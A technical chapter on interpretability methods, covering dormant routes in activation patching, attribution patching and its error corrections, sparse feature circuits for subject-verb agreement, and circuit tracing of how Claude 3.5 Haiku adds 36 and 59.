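Even a well-controlled edit can work through the kind of dormant route that Makelov and colleagues described. Their patch acts along a single direction v, which has length 1, and replaces the base activation's projection on v with that of the source:

h′ = h_base + (p_source − p_base)·v

where each p is the dot product of an activation with v.

Suppose the base activation is (−1, 0, 1), the source activation is (1, 0, 1), and v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections onto v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2·v, or (1, 1, 0), to the base activation, giving (0, 1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, although it is 0 on every natural input. If the later layers compute 2h₂ + h₃, both natural activations give an output of 1, but the patched one gives 3. The patch changes the output through the second coordinate, even though the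 natural activations differ only in the first, which has no effect on the output.

In Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, the output after the patch is also exactly what the researcher hoped for. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and again computes 2h₂ + h₃, so its output is always x. The results of patching from the input 1 into the input −1 are:

| | Activation | Output |
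|---|---|---|
| Base, x = −1 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Source, x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Both patches change the output from −1 to 1. Without intervention, only the third coordinate carries x to the output, and the second patch leaves that coordinate at −1.

Steering can activate a dormant route even more easily, because the researcher chooses the signal instead of taking it from a difference between two inputs. In the toy network, adding 1 to the second coordinate raises the output by 2, although that coordinate is constant on all natural inputs.

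### The dormant route in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired behavior. In this case, the model should behave as if the two names had swapped places.

They searched the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream just after that layer, both of which come after the S-inhibition heads. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. One of these directions could easily distinguish the inputs without affecting the MLP's output.

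The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. At 100 per cent, the model has no preference left on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name. For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that the three name-mover heads cannot read when computing their attention.

| Patch | Preference removed | After dropping the disconnected part | Answers flipped |
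|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | – | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | – | 54.8% |

Patching along the direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, but patching every neuron in the layer slightly strengthened it. If the layer normally carried the names' positions, copying its whole activation should have transferred them. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in it that had an even stronger effect. The success of such a patch is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

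The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Removing its disconnected part weakened its effect only slightly, and it was similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. The S-inhibition heads also write to it. DAS can thus find a direction that the model uses, but its success rate alone doesn't show whether it has done so.

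Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction in an MLP layer could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect vanished when they dropped the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole layer. They also showed that ROME, a method for rewriting a fact by a small change to one weight matrix, is nearly equivalent to such a patch in layers 20 to 35. This would explain the earlier finding that ROME can rewrite a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. The dormant route is no problem for someone who only wants to change the fact, but it misleads anyone who infers from the successful edit where the fact was stored.

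### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, the group that developed DAS rejects the word "illusion" (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They agree that directions of this kind will be common, but attribute them to how networks spread information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents a concept well may still have a large disconnected part. They argue that a weaker effect without that part therefore does not show that the direction is an illusion.

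They demonstrate this on the toy network, using the third coordinate, which everyone accepts as the real route. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the connected part alone changes it only to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect. By the same arithmetic, the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would keep 40 per cent, so the test ranks the wrong direction higher.

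This depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the connected part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in the toy network it removes the loss. The activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The suspect direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction and the connected parts of both candidates lie along it. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the suspect direction in the toy network. Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't define a false mechanism, although it did give very different results for the two candidates in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions.

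Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing behaviour, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2's average preference on this task is much stronger than that. Removing 46.7 per cent of it lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself.

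The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply return one memorised answer, and Wu and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation of factual recall. The names experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, places and templates.

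### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree on the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the names' positions, while the MLP carries hardly any of this information. When they patched the residual stream, 70 per cent of answers followed the patch, compared with 4 per cent for the MLP. They attribute most of the signal to that layer's attention heads acting together.

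Much of the remaining disagreement is about which parts of a model count as real units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the suspect direction take the place of the accepted one. They also acknowledge that the MLP result could arise because the layer contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction disturbs the balance. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that share a signal, and it would be strange for all of those layers to contain hidden signals that cancel almost exactly.

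If the claim is about the model's natural mechanism, Makelov and colleagues have the better argument. Wu and colleagues write that exchanging activations between inputs keeps the model within the states that inputs can produce. This is true when the whole activation is exchanged, but a patch along one direction can produce a state that no input does, such as (0, 1, −1) in the toy network. If the claim is only that a direction gives control over the output, it doesn't matter whether the model would enter such a state without the patch.

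Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, make the same distinction for interventions in general. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, although each value occurs naturally on its own. They found that in real models, patching average differences, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions and using a version of DAS all produced states unlike the natural ones. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate hidden pathways. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

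Nobody knows for certain what an intervention relies on in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to unnatural activations. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. DAS is trained by gradient descent, which takes the easiest route, whether or not it is natural. When the planted pathways were easily detectable, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mostly on them. For subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in one of the larger models.

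Checking how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had better results when they restricted each neuron in the later layers to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared.

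In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions looked suspicious on this test. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception among the four models. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the strongest direction of natural variation and the direction it had originally found, 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons outside their normal range. They treat these successes only as candidates, because later layers may react to the restriction itself.

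The low figures are reassuring about only one kind of hidden pathway. The test misses nearly all cases where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural. It caught at most 2.6 per cent of the cases of this kind that Liu and Chen planted. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, while *Whose Effect Is It?* found such effects mostly in attention. It is therefore still unclear how often ordinary research encounters a dormant pathway.

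Kim and colleagues did not train the surprise feature's direction to raise accuracy, which lowers one of these risks, but they added it at every token, at a strength well outside its usual range, which raises another. An adapted version of Liu and Chen's test could restrict later neurons to the ranges they show when the unsteered model solves a Countdown problem. If the accuracy gain disappeared, it would probably depend on states that the unsteered model does not use when it solves these problems.

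## Attribution patching and the features behind subject-verb agreement

Ablation, patching and steering each need at least one extra run of the model for every component tested. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the SAEs for even a tiny model can have hundreds of thousands of features. To find a circuit of features, researchers therefore estimate most effects from gradients, a method called *attribution patching*. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such estimates to find the features that Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects.

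### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let M(a) be the model's score as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the input fixed. A patch from another input changes the activation by δ, so its true effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a)

Close to any point, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. The gradient M′(a) is the slope of that line, and following the line for a distance δ gives the estimate

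M′(a) · δ

If the activation is a vector, each coordinate has its own slope, and the estimate is the sum of each slope times the change in that coordinate. The method takes little compute because a single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, computes the slopes for all components together. Estimating every patch between two inputs takes one run on each input and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

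The estimate is exact only if the score follows a straight line from a to a + δ. Suppose M(a) = tanh(a), an S-shaped function that is steep near 0 and levels off towards 1 and −1. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(a). Starting from a = 0 with δ = 2, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 2, but the true change is only 0.96 because the curve flattens on the way. Starting from a = 3 with δ = −3, the slope is about 0.01 and the estimate is −0.03, but the true change is −1.00. The second error is more dangerous because it makes an important component look irrelevant.

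*Integrated gradients* reduce both errors by averaging the slope at several points along the path from a to a + δ and multiplying the average by δ. With enough points the result is exact, since the slopes along a path add up to the total change. Marks and colleagues used ten evenly spaced points, starting at the patched end and stopping just short of the original one. For the tanh examples, that gives:

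| Start and change | True effect | One gradient | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, δ = 2 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| a = 3, δ = −3 | −1.00 | −0.03 | −1.14 |

This takes more computation. Each point needs its own backward pass, and components that feed into one another need separate treatment, so the computation grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model.

### From sentence pairs to a circuit

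Marks and colleagues started from pairs of texts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score M is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on the first text and 4 on the second, and the gradient of M with respect to that activation is 0.3. The estimated effect is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so patching this feature alone would multiply the odds of "are" against "is" by about 3.3.

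The estimate multiplies the difference in a feature's activation between the two texts by the output's sensitivity to that feature. A feature therefore scores zero if it has no influence on the verb, or if it is equally active in both texts, as a feature that makes the model expect a verb might be. This means the choice of text pairs determines which behavior the circuit describes.

They trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The SAEs' reconstruction errors accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. To leave the model's computation unchanged, they wrote each activation as the sum of its features and its error, and treated the error as another node that could be included in the circuit.

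They used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, multiplying the score's sensitivity to the later feature by the later feature's sensitivity to the earlier one and by the change in the earlier one. They subtracted any part of the effect that passed through a third feature in between, leaving only the direct influence. They then averaged the estimates over many sentence pairs and kept the nodes and connections whose average effect exceeded a threshold.

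### Small circuits for agreement

The experiments covered four kinds of text, in which the next word has to agree with the noun in bold:

- **Simple:** "The **parents**"
- **Within a relative clause:** "The athlete that the **managers**"
- **Across a relative clause:** "The **athlete** that the managers like"
- **Across a prepositional phrase:** "The **secretaries** near the cars"

Marks and colleagues used mean ablation to measure faithfulness on new sentences. They scaled the scores so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every node set to its mean gets 0. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb. With circuits built from neurons instead, it took about 1,500 to account for half.

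This comparison favors the features in two ways. First, an error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a single neuron, and removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged the circuits. Second, the "neurons" were coordinates of each layer's output, and Arora and colleagues found that these give far larger circuits than the MLP's actual neurons. The faithfulness figures also exclude the first two layers, where many features respond to particular words and would not carry over to new sentences.

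Raising the threshold on the task where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb produced a circuit small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote matching verb forms. A second pathway uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account is plausible, but the circuit preserves only about a fifth of the behaviour.

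The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85 per cent of their features, including many of the features that detect where the phrase begins. This suggests that the model handles the two structures in much the same way. A transfer test would provide stronger evidence by keeping only the relative-clause circuit working and checking whether the model still gets the verb right after a prepositional phrase.

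The simple and within-clause circuits overlapped less with these two, but Marks and colleagues drew them with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which could lower the overlap by itself. For example, if two lists contain the same 80 features and a stricter threshold cuts one of them to 40, their intersection over union drops to 0.5 even though the mechanism is identical.

They also ran the method on texts that a clustering algorithm had grouped by how similarly the model processed them. In one group, the next word was always "to", and the circuit for predicting it appeared to contain two mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and one for phrases like "They asked us to". If so, two partly separate pathways can produce a single behaviour. But they inferred the separation from the graph, and confirming it would require disabling each pathway in turn.

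### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

The most practical test of the method used a classifier that had learned to detect gender instead of profession. Marks and colleagues trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

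They estimated which features affected the classifier's accuracy and got a circuit of 67. After reading examples of text on which each feature fires, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, mostly because they responded to gendered names and pronouns, and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
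|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender would agree with gender 50 per cent of the time. The retraining used the original biased data, so the improvement did not come from better examples. The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced data, which the feature method did not use.

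This result does not depend on the accuracy of the gradient estimates, because the researchers actually removed the features. The estimates only had to produce a shortlist that a person could read. The experiment is a favourable case, since the researchers knew that gender was the unwanted cue and gendered words are easy to recognise. It also does not show that gender and profession have separate mechanisms. To show that, the researchers would also have to remove the other 12 features and find that the classifier could still detect gender.

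### How good the estimates are

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made an early comparison of attribution patching with exact patching. They estimated the effects of connections between heads in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be. But noisy estimates can produce that slope without being too large overall. An R² of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of numbers with that correlation and the same spread give a slope of 0.52.

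Ranking connections by these estimates still recovered known circuits better on two of three tasks than ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests connections by exact patching. A ranking can succeed with inaccurate estimates if it puts most of the important connections near the top. In the IOI task, only six connections outside the circuit had estimates larger than 0.25 in absolute value. The comparison treated circuits that people had worked out by hand as correct, but these contain mistakes.

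Syed and colleagues also describe a case where the method fails completely. If the score is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, it is at its minimum of zero before any patch. The slope there is zero, so the method estimates an effect of zero for every component. Using a different score, such as the difference between two answers' logits, avoids this problem.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. Curvature in the component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore added the next term of the Taylor expansion, which for a single number is

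M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ M′(a) · δ + ½ · M″(a) · δ²

For a vector, the second term uses the whole matrix of second derivatives, but a second backward pass can compute the required product without ever building the matrix. For larger changes, they divided δ into several steps and applied the formula to each one. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

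| Model and task | One gradient | With second term | Second term, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The single-step correction made Pythia-410M's estimates much worse, because the change was too large for two terms to describe. In the last three rows, a large error remained even with five steps, and more steps may not help. On Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3 per cent with ten points and 18.5 per cent with 35, although they should approach the exact effect as points are added. Something other than curvature along the path probably causes the remaining error, perhaps a mismatch between the intervention that the gradients describe and the one that the exact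 patch performs.

Zhang and Wang also treat a high ratio of the second term to the first as a warning sign. In the tanh example that starts at 3, the second term is −0.09 and the first is −0.03, so the ratio is 3 and the warning is justified. Adding the second term still gives only −0.12, far from −1.00. In the example that starts at 0, the second derivative is zero, so the ratio is 0 and there is no warning, even though the estimate is twice the true effect. Four smaller steps would bring that estimate down to 0.98. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only about a third of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

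Such errors can leave an important head out of a circuit. A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, at 0.765, but its estimated effect was 0.174, which ranked 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Adding the second term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Attribution patching seems to work best for SAE features. In two layers of GPT-2, the plain estimates for about 2,500 features per layer had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects on the IOI task. For the same model, the median error was about 5 per cent for single heads and 42 per cent for the whole residual stream. A likely reason is that patching one feature usually changes the activation only slightly, and the terms the estimate neglects grow with the square of the change or faster. Marks and colleagues also found the plain estimates accurate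 for most features and error nodes, but too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients.

### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

A few months later, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead used patterns in the errors, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In a small illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and a component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also tended to have the same sign.

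They allowed 256 exact patches per layer. They used 64 on a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, and added the sample's median error to the estimate for every component they had not measured. If the sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60, for instance, the correction would be 0.02, and the 0.60 would not distort it. They used the other 192 patches on the components with the largest estimates.

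In layers of Gemma 2 9B with 14,336 neurons each, this correction reduced the average error by 17 per cent on IOI, 26 per cent on facts and 20 per cent on subject-verb agreement, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The correction had to come from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. For agreement, the plain estimates were already accurate. In a subset of the prompts, their total error was 1.4 per cent of the total effect, and the correction reduced it to 0.7 per cent.

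Corrections learned on one set of prompts were less reliable on others. They reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual questions but raised it by 52 per cent for one model on IOI.

### An attempt to explain GPT-2 one prompt at a time

Even accurate estimates would not guarantee an understandable circuit. In a forum post, David described applying Marks and colleagues' algorithm to GPT-2 small to try to explain individual predictions in full. For each of five prompts, David checked which tokens the feature with the largest estimated effect promoted. Only two of these features matched the model's prediction. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". A third, which promoted the surnames of various people called Michael, came close on a prompt about basketball.

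Tracing the connections backwards from the two successful features explained little. Of the three strongest influences on each, two had no clear meaning and one promoted casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts, even though the prompts have almost nothing in common. David concluded that SAEs, which approximate each layer separately, do not combine into full explanations, and that dictionaries spanning several layers would work better. The next section covers attribution graphs, which use such dictionaries.

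Five prompts are a small sample. In the agreement study, Marks and colleagues compared pairs of sentences, which removes whatever the two have in common. David instead estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero on one prompt at a time, so general-purpose features that support almost any prediction could rank highly. That might explain why the same features turned up twice. The failure may be due to the dictionaries, the lack of a contrasting sentence, or the estimates. Exact patching of the strongest connections would at least have tested the estimates.

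### Screening first, then exact patching

Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most connections and exact patching to examine the rest, which did better than the estimates alone in their Python task. Exact patching will reveal any estimate that is too large, but a component whose estimate is too small never reaches that stage. The shortlist should therefore be much longer than the expected circuit, and integrated gradients are worth the extra computation where components may have levelled off. Running the estimate in the opposite direction can also help. In the tanh example, going from 3 to 0 gives an estimate of −0.03, while going from 0 to 3 gives 3, which is too large but would certainly put the component on the shortlist.

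Exact patching of single components isn't definitive either. *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of finding circuits by how far the circuits' faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. For IOI in GPT-2, exact patching of connections scored 0.02 and attribution patching 0.03. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49, plain attribution patching 0.16 and a version with integrated gradients 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because the compute it needs limited them to fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together. Backup heads can cause this mismatch, so a circuit also needs to be tested as a whole.

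When researchers compare two conditions, an estimation error can look like a difference in mechanism. Suppose the same component, with the same tanh response, goes from 0 to 3 in condition P and from 3 to 0 in condition Q. Its true effect has a size of about 1 in both, but the estimates are 3 and −0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 would include the component in the circuit for P and exclude it for Q. Before treating a component as specific to one condition, a researcher should patch it exactly in both, even if its estimate in one fell below the threshold.

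## Circuit tracing and the two pathways for addition

David's attempt to explain GPT-2's predictions suggested that features from separate single-layer dictionaries don't combine into full explanations. *Circuit tracing* uses a dictionary that spans all of a model's layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* and used it to study how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that finds its last digit. They then suppressed parts of each pathway to see whether the other still worked.

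### From a dictionary to a graph

A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) is a dictionary whose features stand in for the model's MLP neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The CLT rebuilds the MLP output at layer ℓ as

ŷ(ℓ) = a₁d₁(ℓ) + a₂d₂(ℓ) + …

where the sum covers every feature that reads at layer ℓ or earlier, aⱼ is feature j's activation, and dⱼ(ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction at all layers with few active features.

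Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers. Single-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each of these layers, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature for all of them. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

Replacing every MLP layer with the CLT's reconstructions gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features. The replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports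 98.7 per cent agreement for a different replacement model on that study's own tasks.

A stand-in that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an *error node*, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected stand-in then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

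With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. The direct effect of a source s on a target t is therefore a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and the weight w(s→t) is the sum of all the linear routes from source to target through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose one source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, a second has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5, and an error node contributes 0.5. Ignoring a constant, the target receives 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and it fires if this exceeds its threshold. Unlike the estimates in attribution patching, these values are exact, though only for the stand-in.

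The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every connection and scales each node's inputs so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies the connections along each path from a node to the output, and adds up these products to get the node's influence. For example, if A supplies 10 per cent of the output's input directly, and also 40 per cent of the input to B, which supplies 50 per cent of the output's input, then A's influence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, which removes about 90 per cent of the nodes.

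They then sort the remaining features into groups by hand, because single features are often too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Hand-sorting leaves room for wishful interpretation, although in a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write that they settled the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

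Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Sometimes a path reaches an error node and can't be traced further, because error nodes have no inputs. In a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

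### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition suits the method because researchers can check every feature on every problem. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign. A feature that tracks the approximate sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that tracks last digits appears as a regular grid. They used the plots to correct several feature labels. For example, based on ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

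For 36 + 59, the last-digit pathway starts with features for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") and in 9 ("_9"). These activate the "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. In the size pathway, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates another for "a sum near 92". Late features combine the two results into 95. The full graph also contains a path of medium precision, so "two pathways" is a simplification.

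The combination works because the estimate only has to be right to within 5. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer is 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. No separate step needs to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the size of the sum already reflects it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which carries the 1.

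Features such as "_6 + _9" act like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why some intermediate step of this kind has to exist. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one term for each number and a constant:

p(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + k

It follows that p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4), because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. Then at least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. One layer of such features therefore can't detect a sum directly, but it can detect particular combinations, and a later layer can combine those that give the same result.

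The "_6 + _9" feature is also active outside explicit arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year 1995. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model needed to add 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Suppressing parts of each pathway

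To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They multiplied the activations of a group of features by −1, which changes the model's state twice as much as removing the features would.

Suppressing the "_6" features shut down the whole last-digit pathway, including "_6 + _9" and the features for sums ending in 5. The size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining last digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "_9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. In both experiments, only the last digit of the answer changed.

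Suppressing the low-precision features of either number, by contrast, weakened the features for the approximate sum but did not affect the last-digit pathway. Suppressing "_6 + _9" itself spread the predictions over a range of about 5, roughly what one would expect if the model kept its estimate of the sum's size but lost the last digit.

### Double dissociation

These results resemble a *double dissociation*, a pattern that neuropsychologists use to infer the organisation of the mind from the effects of brain damage. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. If a patient fails at task 1 but can still do task 2, the tasks may depend on different systems, or task 1 may simply be harder. Suppose both draw on one resource, with a normal level of 100, and task 1 needs 80 while task 2 needs 40. Damage that reduces the resource to 60 affects only task 1. Since no reduction could affect only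 task 2, a second patient with the reverse pattern rules out the explanation that task 1 is simply harder. In a well-known example, some patients with very poor short-term memory can still form lasting memories, while some people with amnesia struggle to form lasting memories but have normal short-term memory.

The inference to separate systems is still not secure. In the toy model's shared design, removing a harms only P and removing b harms only Q, although a and b feed the same circuit. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to an artificial network for reading words could impair its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind. Researchers who look at many damaged brains or ablations and report only the clearest cases can also find a matching pair by chance. A damaged system may also compensate, as the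 backup heads in GPT-2 do, so its remaining abilities need not reflect how it worked before.

For addition, the two "tasks" are getting the last digit right and getting the size right. The model's answers show the first half of the dissociation, because 98 and 91 have the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Ameisen and colleagues describe the second half in terms of internal features that remained active. The matching output would be an answer of the wrong size that still ends in 5, such as 75 or 85. One would also want to see both patterns across many sums.

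The "_6" and low-precision features are close to the input, where suppressing them would produce a dissociation even in a shared circuit. Suppressing "_6 + _9" tests a deeper step, so it is better evidence that the last digit has its own computation. The experiment supports two partly separate pathways for this sum but does not show a full double dissociation.

Even a full one would not show separate circuits or routing in the sense used so far, because both pathways run on the same input, the answer depends on both, and nothing in the graph acts as a gate between them.

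### What constrained patching guarantees

A CLT feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes 2 units at layer 2 and 2 units at layer 3, and in the real model layer 3 writes its 2 units only because it reads what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher added the feature at both layers, the effect at layer 3 would be counted twice, because layer 3 would produce 2 units in response to the change at layer 2 and the researcher would add another 2.

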